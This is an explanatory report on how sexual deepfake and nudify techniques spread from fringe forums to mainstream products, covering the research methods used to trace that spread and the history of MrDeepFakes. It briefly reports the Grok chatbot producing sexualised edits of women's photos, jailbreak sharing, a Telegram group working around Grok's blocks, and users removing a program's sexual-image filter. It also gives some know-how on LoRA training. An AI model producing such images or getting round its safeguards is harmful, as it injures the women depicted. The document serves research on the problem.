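# How AI misuse techniques move from fringe communities to mainstream platforms, and what has interrupted them

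## The path from a forum to a commercial product

Sexual deepfakes, which are AI-made sexual images or videos of real people who did not consent to them, are the best-documented example of a wider pattern in AI misuse. People first develop a harmful technique in a fringe community, meaning a small or lightly moderated online space such as a dedicated forum, a 4chan thread or a closed Telegram group. Later, strangers with no special skill use the same technique through a website, an app or a mainstream platform such as YouTube, X, Instagram or an app store. Voice cloning for fraud and chatbots sold to criminals may or may not have spread the same way.

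In late 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting videos that put celebrities' faces on porn performers' bodies, according to VICE's *Deepfakes were created as a way to own women's bodies*. Cole, a reporter at VICE's technology site Motherboard, told the public broadcaster KQED that the method required many photographs of one face, a video to put it on, and a few hours of computing. The Next Web (2018) noted that it also required enough technical confidence to keep out most would-be imitators.

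Nudify tools are websites, apps or bots that turn an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude or sexual image. By 2026, this takes one photo and a tap. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue, counted 181 websites offering such tools. Together the sites drew over 40 million visitors a month, and prices started at about a dollar an image.

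Deepfakes now take less effort to make, and this has changed who is at risk. Cole said in 2018 that Reddit users were already asking whether the method would work on people they knew, and thought that it would, given enough pictures. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examined 24,105 sexual deepfakes collected from one 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026 and found that 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Some of that gap probably comes from the choice of site, since MrDeepFakes, a forum that earlier researchers had studied, allowed only celebrity targets and 4chan has no such rule. The software that sorted celebrities from everyone else was also right only 88% of the time on a test set of 100 images.

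### Six stages

Six stages separate the 2017 method from the 2026 websites:

1. First use in a fringe community. Someone posts results, and others ask how to get them.
2. Guides. A guide is a written or video tutorial that lets a newcomer repeat the technique.
3. A packaged tool. Somebody wraps the steps in a program that other people can install.
4. A paid service. An operator runs the tool on rented computers and sells the results, so the customer installs nothing.
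5. Distribution through mainstream platforms. Search results, app stores, advertisements and social media posts bring in customers who have never seen the forum.
6. A feature in a mainstream product. A large company's own software does the job.

Face-swapping went through the first three stages quickly. The Next Web reported that the Reddit community grew to 15,000 members in six weeks around the new year of 2018, and that members added scripts that made the process easier. Some of them built FakeApp, a desktop program for people who could not write code, and released it in January 2018. Users still needed plenty of pictures and a computer with a good graphics card, and the how-to guides of the time estimated that one video took about half a day's work, according to FactorDaily's *Desi Deepfakes are already a thing*.

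DeepNude, an "undressing" program that went on sale in 2019, needed only one photo of a clothed person. It was something between a packaged tool and a paid service, because customers paid $50 but ran the software on their own machines. The BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down* reported that DeepNude's makers withdrew it that June after an article in Motherboard, writing that "the probability that people will misuse it is too high".

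General-purpose AI models that could do the same thing to anyone from one picture had arrived by 2023 and turned such programs into an industry, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. Operators put those models behind a website and charged for each image. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2024) audited 20 of these services. An article from USENIX, the computing association that published the study, describes sites that pay commissions of up to 50% to anyone who brings in customers. Promoters post referral links and earn money or credits when others sign up or buy. Some operators also sell a ready-made connection to their system, so that a newcomer can open a nudify site without building the system themselves.

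Mainstream distribution is harder to see from outside. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 25% of visits to the ten most visited nudify sites came from search engines and 3.6% from social media. Another 52.4% were direct, meaning that the visitor typed the address or had it saved. Traffic data cannot show whether those visitors learned the address from a forum, a private chat or an advertisement.

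The last stage came in December 2025, when X users had the chatbot Grok edit women's photographs into sexualised images and post them directly in public replies, which combined several stages.

### What each advance takes out of the work

To make a sexual deepfake from scratch, a person would have to build an AI model that can generate realistic images of people, train it on a particular person's face, and know how to run it. Different inventions removed different parts of this work.

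An open-weight model is an AI model whose files anyone can download, run and alter. Its users don't have to build a model themselves, which only a well-funded laboratory could do. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) contrasts open-weight models with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's website or software connection. The developer of a closed model can refuse a request, filter a picture before the user sees it, or cancel an account. Once someone has copied an open-weight model to a home computer, the developer can do none of these things. The best-known family of open-weight image models, Stable Diffusion, came out in 2022. Newer open-weight video models can animate a single photograph into a short clip.

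A general image model still can't reproduce a given private person's likeness. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a small add-on file that gives it that ability. An image model consists largely of big grids of numbers, and ordinary retraining adjusts all of them, which is slow and expensive. Training a LoRA leaves each original grid, W, unchanged and produces only a correction to it, so the adapted model uses W + BA. B is a tall, thin grid and A is a short, wide one. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million numbers. If B is 8 columns wide and A is 8 rows tall, together they hold 16,000 numbers, less than 2% as many. Hawkins and colleagues found that a LoRA of a real person could take as few as 20 images and about 15 minutes to train on a consumer computer. Once one person has collected the pictures and trained the LoRA, anyone who downloads the file can skip both steps.

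None of this is much use to somebody who does not know which files to get or how they fit together. Guides explain this, and much of the teaching happens in conversation. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "educators" for forum members who write tutorials, keep lists of working links, and answer questions when a beginner's set-up fails.

One-click nudify tools remove the remaining barriers, so customers no longer need to have the hardware, install software, choose a model or find someone to teach them. They upload a photo and, after a few free tries, pay.

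An experiment on faked speech, not nudity, gives a rough idea of how much the right tool helps. Greenstadt and Dolan-Gavitt (2023), in *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?*, asked 39 people with good computer skills to make a video of someone saying a set sentence in limited time, using any tools they liked, and 23.1% produced a complete fake. In a second group of 29, who used tools the researchers had picked, 58.6% managed to fit the speech to the video. The comparison is loose because the two groups did not face quite the same test of success, and neither group's work was good enough to reliably fool detection software or human examiners. Still, the second group did far better, and the obvious difference was that its members did not have to find their own tools.

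Each of these advances saves the user effort, but the last one also makes the seller dependent on other companies. Someone running an open-weight model at home depends on almost nobody, while someone selling nudify images to the public needs a web host, a way to take payments and a source of customers. The companies that a service depends on but that don't run it are its intermediaries, and they can withdraw. Outsiders therefore have the most ways to interrupt a technique at the stage when it becomes easiest to use.

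### Two frameworks

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) tries to list every kind of technology that sexual deepfakes depend on. It identifies eleven, in five roles, based on more than a hundred sources, including journalism, court papers, academic studies and companies' terms of service. It includes only technologies whose role several sources confirmed.

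| Role | Technologies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets; AI models; the apps and sites through which people use them | Stable Diffusion; DeepNude |
| Distribution | Places where people post the images | X; MrDeepFakes |
| Proliferation and discovery | Communities of deepfake makers; search engines; advertising platforms; app stores | The original Reddit forum; Google Search |
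| Infrastructure | Developer platforms; critical service providers such as web hosts and login services | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models; Cloudflare |
| Monetisation | Payment processors | Card networks; cryptocurrency |

The list is most useful for showing where nobody is acting. Ding and colleagues marked which of the eleven technologies are covered by the one US federal law on the subject and by each of 63 state laws. Only five of the state laws explicitly addressed technology companies or toolmakers. The rest targeted individuals who make, request or share the images. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours, which covers distribution but not the other four roles.

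The map is weakest on the links between its parts. Ding and colleagues know of no study of which AI models the commercial nudify tools use, and they leave to future work how the rest of the system responds when one part changes its rules. The map also doesn't show timing, so it can include both a forum and an app store without indicating which came first or whether either contributed to the other.

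For growth over time there is an older model, written about cybercrime in general. Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, treat criminals as entrepreneurs. On the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the group described them as running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". They cannot raise venture capital or sell shares, so profits have to cover both wages and new products. In the summary by Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, the model has six stages. A nudify business, which is not one of its original cases, fits them fairly well:

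- Preconditions are whatever has to exist before anyone can start. For nudify tools these would be open-weight image models and a public full of people who post photos of themselves.
- Barriers to entry are what keeps most people out at first, such as skill or hardware. Guides and LoRAs lower them.
- Pathways to scale are the routes from a few users to many, such as referral links, advertisements and app stores.
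- Bottlenecks slow that growth. Card payments are a likely one, since a payment company can refuse the business.
- Absence of defenders means that nobody is both able and motivated to stop the activity, or that those who try cannot get anywhere. A woman whose photo a stranger uploads controls none of the systems involved.
- Saturation is the limit that growth eventually reaches, for example when rival sellers compete for the same customers. A price of a dollar an image, across 181 sites, might be an early sign of it, or might only reflect cheap computing.

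Hughes and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the original model, find that its account of straight-line diffusion does not explain how sceptical much of the criminal underground has been about AI tools. Many experiments fail before they reach any scale, so a list of stages based only on the successes will make the path look smoother than it is. The same warning applies to the path from forum to mainstream product.

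### Which way do techniques travel?

There are good reasons to doubt that misuse techniques move from forums to mainstream products, as the six stages imply. DeepNude's anonymous creator told VICE that the program was based on Pix2Pix, an algorithm by University of California researchers, according to The Next Web (2019). That technique went from a laboratory to a product on sale, with no sign of a forum in between. Companies, not forum members, released Stable Diffusion and its successors. Hughes and colleagues argue more broadly that the criminal underground has little capacity to invent technology and mostly adapts mature, legitimate products, and they found the same with AI. With Grok, the mainstream product came first, and a fringe community then formed around it, a Telegram group with thousands of members trying to get past its blocks.

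Part of the disagreement is about what "technique" means. The underlying algorithm nearly always comes from a university or a company. The practice of using it on real women without their consent, and teaching others to do so, came from the Reddit forum in 2017. The same case can therefore involve a capability that spread from a laboratory and a form of abuse that spread from a forum.

Dates alone cannot show whether a commercial product took its method from a forum. If a method appears on 4chan in March and in a paid app in June, the app's maker may have learned it from 4chan, or both may have picked up the same open-weight model when it came out in February. To show that one got the method from the other, a researcher needs evidence of something passing between them, such as a shared file, a copied guide or a referral link. Closing a forum or removing its guides should slow the products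 down if forums supply them, but if the products come first, the decisions that matter are those of the companies releasing them.

Most of the evidence on either side concerns sexual deepfakes, because the abuse has a public history going back to 2017 and much of it happens where researchers can watch. Cui and colleagues chose 4chan partly because requests and replies there are public and numerous. Nudify sellers also have to advertise to strangers, which leaves a trail of advertisements, links and web traffic. Fraudsters who use cloned voices have good reason to avoid leaving one. Hughes and colleagues found that the literature on criminal uses of AI consists largely of theory, laboratory simulations and reports from security companies, which have an interest in making small experiments look like a large threat. They found only three earlier studies that used data from the forums themselves.

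## How researchers trace a technique from one site to another

The simplest way to trace an item that spreads by copying, such as an image, a link or a file, is to find the earliest copy on each site and compare the dates. *The Web Centipede* (2017) did this with links to news stories on Twitter, six Reddit communities and /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan. Most links appeared on only one of the three sites. Of the links that reached all three, Reddit had the earliest copy more than half the time and /pol/ about one time in eight, a small share given the board's reputation for originating content.

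Missing posts can make a technique seem to have reached a site later than it did, but never earlier, so the site with the most complete archive will tend to look like the origin. 4chan's threads disappear within days, so researchers depend on outside archives. Medeiros and colleagues could go back only to June 9, 2025, the earliest date their archive covered, and they stopped on November 21, when the community they were following moved to a board whose archives forbid automated collection. Gaba and De Cristofaro (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces*, tried to collect AI-made images from a /pol/ archive that blocked their software, and had to get the posts from researchers who already held them. Guides are also hard to date, and many of those that Medeiros and colleagues had read were offline by the time they submitted their paper.

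Techniques that start in private groups are harder to trace, because outsiders usually have no archive of those groups. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a chatbot to give answers its maker has blocked, found that they reached websites an average of 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord. It also found that some Discord users asked others not to post them publicly. If a technique starts in a closed Telegram group and somebody later describes it on Reddit, any dataset built from public posts will list Reddit as the origin.

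The researcher also has to decide when two items count as the same. For images, researchers usually use a perceptual hash, a short code calculated from a picture so that near-identical pictures get near-identical codes, even after resizing. Gaba and De Cristofaro used one to compare about 100 images from /pol/ threads with more than 800 from an X account known for carrying /pol/ material, and found similar pictures in both. Since the account was already known for this, the matches confirm copying but add little evidence about its direction. Techniques are harder to match than images. Two people who learned from the same guide will post different pictures, so only the guide's address or a shared file can link them.

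### Estimating influence with Hawkes processes

The dates when a technique first appeared on each site don't show what happened after the first copy. Someone may post it early on one board with no effect, while a later site brings it to a wide audience. Hawkes processes, statistical models that Alan Hawkes published in 1971, use the timing of all the posts instead. They assume that each post makes further posts more likely for a while, both on its own site and on others.

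Suppose there are two communities, a forum and a mainstream platform. The expected number of posts about some technique on the platform in hour t is:

r(t) = b + W × [g(t − t₁) + g(t − t₂) + …] + V × [g(t − s₁) + g(t − s₂) + …]

Here b is the background rate, the rate at which posts would appear anyway because people heard about the technique elsewhere or thought of it themselves. The times of earlier forum posts are t₁, t₂ and so on, and the times of earlier platform posts are s₁, s₂ and so on. W is the total number of extra platform posts that one forum post causes, V is the total that one platform post causes, and g spreads each total over the following hours, with most of it coming early. The forum has its own equation, with a separate background rate and weights.

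Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Let b be 0.05 posts an hour, or one every 20 hours. Let W be 0.4, so that ten forum posts cause four platform posts on average, and let g put half of the effect in the first hour, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on. After a single forum post, and with nothing else going on, the platform's rate looks like this:

| Hours since the forum post | Background | Added by the forum post | Total rate | Chance that a platform post in this hour came from the forum |
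|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 33% |

The last column is the forum post's share of the total rate. Nobody knows where a particular user saw the technique, so the model attributes its use to each possible source in proportion to that source's share of the rate.

Now suppose someone does post on the platform in hour 2, and someone else posts there in hour 3. With V at 0.2, the hour-2 post adds 0.10 to the rate in hour 3, bringing it to 0.20. A quarter of that rate is background, a quarter comes directly from the forum post, and half comes from the hour-2 post. But the hour-2 post was 67% likely to have come from the forum. Adding the direct quarter to two-thirds of the half gives the forum about 58% of the credit for the hour-3 post, although its author may never have visited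 the forum.

In real studies, researchers work backwards from the times of the posts, using software to estimate the background rates, the weights and the shape of the fading. *The Web Centipede* fitted a separate model for each link, counted posts minute by minute, and let each post influence others for up to 12 hours. It estimated only direct influence, from one site to the next. The chain of credit in the example above comes from the same team's paper a year later, *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities* (Zannettou and colleagues, 2018), which applied the method to memes.

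Zannettou and colleagues used perceptual hashes to group images into about 12,600 memes and followed them through five communities: /pol/, the social network Gab, the Reddit community The_Donald, the rest of Reddit, and Twitter. /pol/ posted the most meme images, about 1.57 million, and was the largest outside source of memes for Reddit, The_Donald and Gab. Twitter got more from Reddit than from /pol/. When the team divided each community's influence by the number of memes it had posted, /pol/ ranked last. A hundred meme posts on /pol/ led to about four posts elsewhere, compared with about 46 for a hundred on The_Donald. The researchers compare the board to natural selection because it produces a huge number of memes and only the fittest spread to other communities.

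The same board is therefore a major source by the first measure and an inefficient one by the second, so whether fringe communities matter depends on which measure is used. A regulator who wants to know how much of a mainstream platform's abuse began on a forum needs the first, while the second is better for judging whether a given forum post is worth worrying about.

The sample also favours fringe communities. Zannettou and colleagues built their list of memes from images posted on /pol/, The_Donald and Gab, so it leaves out any meme that circulated only on Twitter and the rest of Reddit.

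The 2018 study describes Hawkes models as a far better way to assess causes than comparing timelines, which is true up to a point. The background rate accounts for influence from the rest of the internet, but these models hold it constant, so it can't account for a sudden event that reaches two communities at different speeds. If forum users always react to a new open-weight model within an hour, and platform users within three hours, the fitted Hawkes model will attribute the platform's posts to the forum even if nobody on the platform has heard of the forum. *Causal Structure Learning in Hawkes Processes with Complex Latent Confounder Networks* (2025) sets out conditions under which an algorithm can detect hidden sources like this. The 2018 study did not correct for them.

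Researchers have since used the method to study conspiracy theories, in *Soros, Child Sacrifices, and 5G* (2021), and Russian media and Telegram channels, in *Partial Mobilization* (2023), but no published study appears to have applied it to AI misuse. The closest work is a survey, *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026), which gives the formula and warns that a coordinated network of AI-run accounts could inflate the background rate and so look like widespread public interest.

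The gap has practical causes. A Hawkes model needs many copies of the same recognisable item, each with an exact time, from every site that matters. Memes and news links meet those requirements, but methods for making sexual deepfakes mostly don't, and much of the traffic runs through private groups. A 12-hour window would also be far too short for something that takes people weeks to learn. Links to guides and LoRA files are the most promising items to trace because people copy them exactly, and a researcher could follow them with a longer window.

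### Labelling posts by what they do

Another approach is to look at what people in a community are doing for one another. Medeiros and colleagues did this with 282,154 comments from one long-running 4chan thread series, and it took several steps:

1. They read samples of posts and wrote a codebook, a list of labels with rules for applying them. Besides educators, the roles include "requester", for people who ask, and "genner", for people who post generated images. Other labels cover actions and the resources that a post mentions. One post can carry several.
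2. Two researchers labelled 400 posts independently, and a third settled the disagreements that remained after discussion. Their agreement score was 0.71, on a measure that treats partly matching labels as a disagreement.
3. They trained a text classifier on those 400 posts and ran it on the rest. Simple keyword matching did the job for resources, which have recognisable names.
4. They compared the automatic labels with human ones on 200 fresh posts.

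The scores in the last step were F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a label's uses that are correct with the share of true cases it catches. Resources scored 0.92, roles 0.85 and actions only 0.68. Most errors were missed labels, so the counts are probably too low.

The team then used the labels to look for people who changed role, such as someone who at first only chatted and later posted their own images. Following a person this way requires a name, and more than 95% of the posts had none, so the analysis of role changes covers only 391 named users, who wrote 12,069 of the comments. They may not resemble the anonymous majority, since someone who picks a name on a site that doesn't require one probably wants a reputation.

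Anyone already making images when the study window opened on June 9 appears as a maker from their first post, so the study cannot count them as having learned. More than half of the named users who took up image-making had earlier dealt with an educator, but that figure is hard to interpret without the matching one for named users who did not. If a similar share of those who never took it up had also dealt with an educator, such contact would not predict who starts making images.

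The classifier trained on 4chan performed poorly on Reddit, where posts were longer and covered more subjects. The researchers instead searched Reddit for the names of 54 commercial nudify tools and for referral links. Of the 400 posts checked, 399 did mention a tool, but this search finds advertising rather than teaching. The study can therefore compare what the two sites are mostly used for, but it can't follow people or instructions from one to the other.

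### Web traffic, and what "direct" hides

Once a website offers a technique, researchers can try to measure where its visitors come from. They have no access to the site's own records, so they buy estimates from companies such as Similarweb. In *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) started from tools it already knew about, used Similarweb's "similar sites" function to find others with related content, audiences and links, and then looked up the traffic for May 2025. It found 31 sites this way. This method would miss a site that doesn't resemble any of the known ones.

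Similarweb's traffic totals are rough but usable. *Measuring user interactions with websites* compared them with data from Google Analytics, which site owners install themselves, on 86 websites. Similarweb's numbers were lower, and the study suggests raising them by about 20% for visits and 40% for unique visitors, although it adds that Google's count of unique visitors is probably too high. The two sources ranked sites similarly, so researchers can be fairly confident that one nudify site is much bigger than another, but not about exactly how many people visited. The totals may be less accurate for nudify sites than for those 86, because some operators spread one service across several web addresses. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* describes this practice, including pages that exist only to pass visitors on to the real site. This splits one service's traffic into several counts,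 and a visitor who clicked an advertisement can seem to have come from the operator's own relay page.

Data on where visits come from is less reliable than data on total visits. When someone clicks a link, the browser usually passes along the address of the page they came from, and analytics companies use it to sort visits into search, social media, referrals and other categories. Visits without this information are labeled "direct". According to *Dark social*, the label originally covered people who typed an address or clicked a saved bookmark, but the growth of private messaging changed that. An Adobe support reply in *Understanding a sudden increase in Direct channel traffic* (2026) defines direct traffic as visits for which no usable referrer or campaign information is available.

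Direct traffic is hard to use for tracing how techniques spread because it combines visitors who found a site in different ways. It includes someone who reads the name of a nudify site on 4chan and types it in, and often someone who taps a link in a Telegram chat. Repeat visits also obscure how a person first found the site, even when the first visit is recorded properly. If someone clicks an Instagram ad in January, bookmarks the site and comes back nine times, nine of the ten visits are direct and one is social, although Instagram brought them in.

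The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 52.4% of traffic to the biggest nudify sites was direct. This is weak evidence of hidden word of mouth, because the trade publication Practical Ecommerce gives 20% to 60% as the typical range for any website. It also warns that visits from a campaign on the chat service Discord could be counted as direct. The Institute's breakdown would also miss phone visits if it was built on the data feed in Similarweb's *Visits by Marketing Channel*, which estimates only desktop visits.

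ISD (2026) also reported that a significant amount of the referral traffic to nudify sites comes from mainstream social media rather than unregulated communities. This is good evidence that mainstream platforms send visitors, but much weaker evidence that fringe communities don't, because clicks on YouTube links usually record where the visitor came from and clicks in private chats often don't.

### Synthetic control

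The methods so far describe how techniques spread, but researchers use synthetic control to judge the effect of an interruption. When a court, company or legislature acts against one community, activity elsewhere may rise or fall, but it might have done so anyway. Synthetic control estimates what would have happened without the action by combining data from groups that the action should not have affected.

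Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, used it to study other sites after two events a week apart: the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on April 28, 2025, and MrDeepFakes closed on May 5. On each site they took the section devoted to sexual deepfakes as the treated group and the site's other pornographic sections as comparison groups. If Y₁(t), Y₂(t) and so on are the weekly posts in the comparison groups, the synthetic version of the deepfake section is a weighted sum:

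S(t) = w₁Y₁(t) + w₂Y₂(t) + … + wₙYₙ(t)

The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The software picks the weights that make S(t) match the number of posts in the deepfake section as closely as possible in the weeks before the event, then keeps them fixed. The estimated effect in any later week is the actual number of posts minus S(t).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best mix is 70% of one section and 30% of another. If those sections have 100 and 200 posts in a week after the event, the synthetic figure is 70 + 60 = 130. If the deepfake section actually had 180 posts that week, the gap is 50 posts.

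A gap of 50 could be noise, so the researchers run a placebo test. For each comparison group, they pretend that the event hit that group instead, build a synthetic version of it, and measure the gap. Some groups may be hard to match even before the event, so the researchers divide each group's average squared weekly gap after the event by its average squared weekly gap before it. In the example, if the gap was usually about 5 before the event and about 50 after it, the ratio is 2,500 divided by 25, or 100. They then rank the ratios. If the event had an effect, the treated group should be at or near the top.

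The p-value is the chance of ranking at least that high if the event had no effect. With ten groups, the treated one and nine others, and no real effect, each group is equally likely to rank first, so the treated group would do so one time in ten by luck alone. The p-value therefore can't go below 0.10, however large the gap or however many weeks of data are added. Getting below the customary 0.05 takes at least 21 groups.

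The 4chan part of the study had too few boards to produce a low p-value. The site has 13 boards for adult material, and only ten passed the checks on data quality and fit. Requests on the board being studied rose above the synthetic figure, and it ranked first among the ten, which gave a p-value of 0.10. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mark this result with the same asterisk as the others because it is the lowest value possible, but a board would still rank first by chance one time in ten. On the other two sites, comparisons with 27 to 56 groups gave p-values between 0.018 and 0.037 for the sections that ranked first.

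A small p-value doesn't show what caused the gap. The method assumes that the event did not affect the comparison groups. If users abandoned neighbouring sections to post deepfakes, S(t) would drop and the gap would look too big. Other events in the same weeks can also affect the gap. 4chan was offline from April 14 to 25, 2025, and came back three days before the House vote. On one of the other sites, activity began to diverge from its synthetic version in mid-March, around a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reran that analysis with the deadline as the starting date, and the gap remained, but they could not tell whether users were reacting to the British law or anticipating the American one.

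The method also does not track individuals. It counts posts and newly active accounts, so an increase after a site closes could equally be due to people moving from that site or to newcomers who read about it in the news.

### What researchers choose not to collect or name

Researchers in this field limit what they collect or who can see it, because the material itself harms the people in it. Medeiros and colleagues never viewed or saved an image. They worked from text and from the page's code, which showed whether a post had a picture attached. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro collected no images either. Cui and colleagues did collect images, but they limited access to their own team, offered its members mental health support, and released their code without the images.

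The choice of method affects the findings. Medeiros and colleagues read only text and found that 0.4% of requests for a sexual deepfake got an answer. Cui and colleagues used face recognition to check whether the person in a request appeared in a generated image anywhere in the same thread, and found a match for 22.6%. The two teams studied different boards, so some of the difference may be real. Some of it surely comes from the method, since reading only text misses finished images posted without a formal reply. Quoting only one of these figures gives a misleading idea of how well such boards serve their users.

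Quoting posts is also risky, because readers can search for an exact phrase and find the original thread. Medeiros and colleagues paraphrased every post they included and checked that a search would not find the original. They also reported the thread to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children because some posts referred to minors.

The teams disagreed about what they were allowed to collect. Medeiros and colleagues excluded the board that Cui and colleagues studied, saying that its archives prohibit automated tools. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro collected data from the same board through an archive and reported that they had not violated any site's terms.

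The hardest decision is whether to name a site, because a published name can send new users to it and raise it in search results. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro name 4chan, which is already widely known, and call the other two "Website A" and "Website B". They will consider giving the names to other researchers after checking who is asking and why. Cui and colleagues likewise withhold the name of an archive that keeps deleted models available. Withholding names protects victims but makes it harder to study how techniques travel. If one team follows activity into an unnamed site and another follows activity out of one, readers can't tell whether it is the same site, and the activity can't be traced further unless the two teams talk to each other.

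## Face-swap videos, from Reddit to MrDeepFakes and its closure

MrDeepFakes grew out of r/deepfakes, the Reddit forum where sexual deepfake abuse began, and closed in May 2025. Few sites in this field have such a complete record, since researchers have studied the forum, the site, and what happened on other sites after it closed. Researchers who hide the names of other abusive sites have been willing to name this one. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) named it because earlier papers already had and because it was the top search result for celebrity sexual deepfakes.

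### Two months on Reddit

In *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*, Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023) sorted 1,256 archived threads from r/deepfakes by subject, by hand. The threads date from December 14, 2017 to February 7, 2018, when Reddit banned the forum. Nearly half (49.2%) dealt with technical problems, such as software errors, and another 17.6% were requests, mostly for fakes of particular people. Only 4.2% shared finished videos, but that share may be too low because the archive lacks anything that members or moderators deleted before it could be copied.

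Many people were stuck on the same technical steps, so there was a ready audience for FakeApp, a desktop program that handled them. Members released it in January 2018, and it soon spread beyond the forum. *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021) cites a FakeApp support thread on a different subreddit and a program from February 17, 2018, ten days after the ban, that was offered as an alternative to FakeApp.

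Press coverage brought in many of the newcomers. *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (Mirsky and Lee, 2020) describes a media frenzy followed by a large number of new videos. One member later wrote on MrDeepFakes that 100,000 people had tuned in because of the media. Ding and colleagues give the same figure for the size of the largest communities of deepfake makers. The coverage also alerted lawmakers and platforms. Twitter and Discord removed deepfake communities at around the same time as Reddit.

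### After the ban

The oldest post on the MrDeepFakes forum dates from February 15, 2018, eight days after the end of r/deepfakes. The new forum was much quieter than the old one for its first few years. According to Timmerman and colleagues, it averaged about 725 posts a month from January 2020 to August 2021, or 9.5% of the number on r/deepfakes in January 2018, the subreddit's busiest month. A member complained in August 2018 that the bans had cost the community many of its people and that it might not survive another blow.

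The 90% drop exaggerates the ban's effect because it is measured from January 2018, the height of a craze, and interest would probably have fallen anyway. The researchers had no similar, unbanned community for comparison. They also counted forum posts rather than viewers, and could not analyse a busy, mainly Russian-speaking Telegram group devoted to the leading face-swap program.

Offers of paid work increased as conversation declined. In about two months, r/deepfakes had 14 threads offering to pay for a deepfake, or seven a month. MrDeepFakes had 70 in August 2021. The 900% increase sounds more dramatic than it is because the starting number is so small, but MrDeepFakes had also set up a section for paid requests, which Reddit never had. Of all the request threads on the forum, paid and unpaid, 98.5% were for sexual material.

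Timmerman and colleagues blame part of this on how broad the ban was. Reddit removed the technical help together with the sexual videos, so people who wanted to learn face-swapping for film effects or comedy had to learn it on a pornography site. Of 30 deepfake tutorials the team sampled on YouTube, 56.7% linked to the page of one of two face-swap programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The page for DeepFaceLab, the more popular program, directed readers in eight places to MrDeepFakes for help. The tutorials that linked to or mentioned these programs had 86.6% of the views in the sample. Stack Overflow, the usual place to ask programming questions, had 15 questions about DeepFaceLab, and only six had answers.

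Beginners were therefore moving from a mainstream platform to a fringe community, and the forum did not have to advertise to them. A platform could have interrupted this by acting on the links, without taking action against the software or the forum.

The researchers recommend separate, well-moderated places to learn face-swapping. These might help people who never wanted the pornography, but would probably do little to slow those who did. The developers of another program, FaceSwap, refused to give technical help with sexual uses, but Han and colleagues found that members of MrDeepFakes preferred DeepFaceLab, whose developer had no such objection and was active on the forum. Technical discussion also continued at MrDeepFakes even though there was a subreddit for non-sexual deepfakes.

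### What MrDeepFakes became

Han and colleagues copied the text of MrDeepFakes' video site and forum in October and November 2023, without downloading any videos. They found that after quiet early years, uploads and paid requests had grown quickly since 2021, along with Google searches for deepfakes. The site held 42,986 videos showing at least 3,803 people, and visitors had watched them more than 1.5 billion times. The forum had about 611,000 accounts, but just 657 people had uploaded over 95% of the videos. By July 2024, MrDeepFakes was among the 10,000 most visited websites in the world.

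Search engines helped people find sites like this one. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher whose work Ding and colleagues cite, ran 6,000 Google searches about deepfakes of 100 public figures. Nearly all the searches that combined a person's name with the topic of deepfakes returned a deepfake pornography site on the first page.

The site's rules allowed only videos of celebrities, defined as people with at least 100,000 followers on most social networks or 200,000 on TikTok. Han and colleagues looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often and found that 95.3% were women and 14% fell far short of the threshold. They found no online presence for 29 of them. Two uploaders had made more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters, most of whom were little known online. The true share of private people was probably higher, because the researchers did not check the less frequent targets.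 But some women may have deleted their accounts after appearing in a fake, which would make them look less famous than they had been.

Requests for videos of private people also got through. One buyer supplied a few photos and asked for a video of someone he described as his partner. Moderators did not intervene, and a week later he reported that a seller had delivered it.

Buying was simple, and sellers competed for the work. The forum had 830 paid requests, and 94.7% of them got a reply, in a median time of 16 hours. Over 90% of buyers posted only one public request, possibly because they dealt privately with a seller afterward. Most negotiations happened in private messages, so the price data come from only 58 posts. The average price was $87.50, and moderators told buyers to distrust anything under $50. For one very complicated scene, a moderator advised hiring a film-effects professional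 for at least $500 to $1,500, and probably more.

The same moderators and sellers also taught other members. The main guide to DeepFaceLab had two million views. Accounts less than 45 days old started 39.3% of the 3,256 question threads, and 80.6% of these threads received a reply, typically within a few hours. Members also shared collections of face images of particular people, almost always for free, which saved others the most tedious part of the job. They followed research closely, linking to the code behind 43 academic papers, six of them published in the year of the study. When developers built a filter against sexual images into a free program, members published altered versions without it.

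#### Two interruptions before the closure

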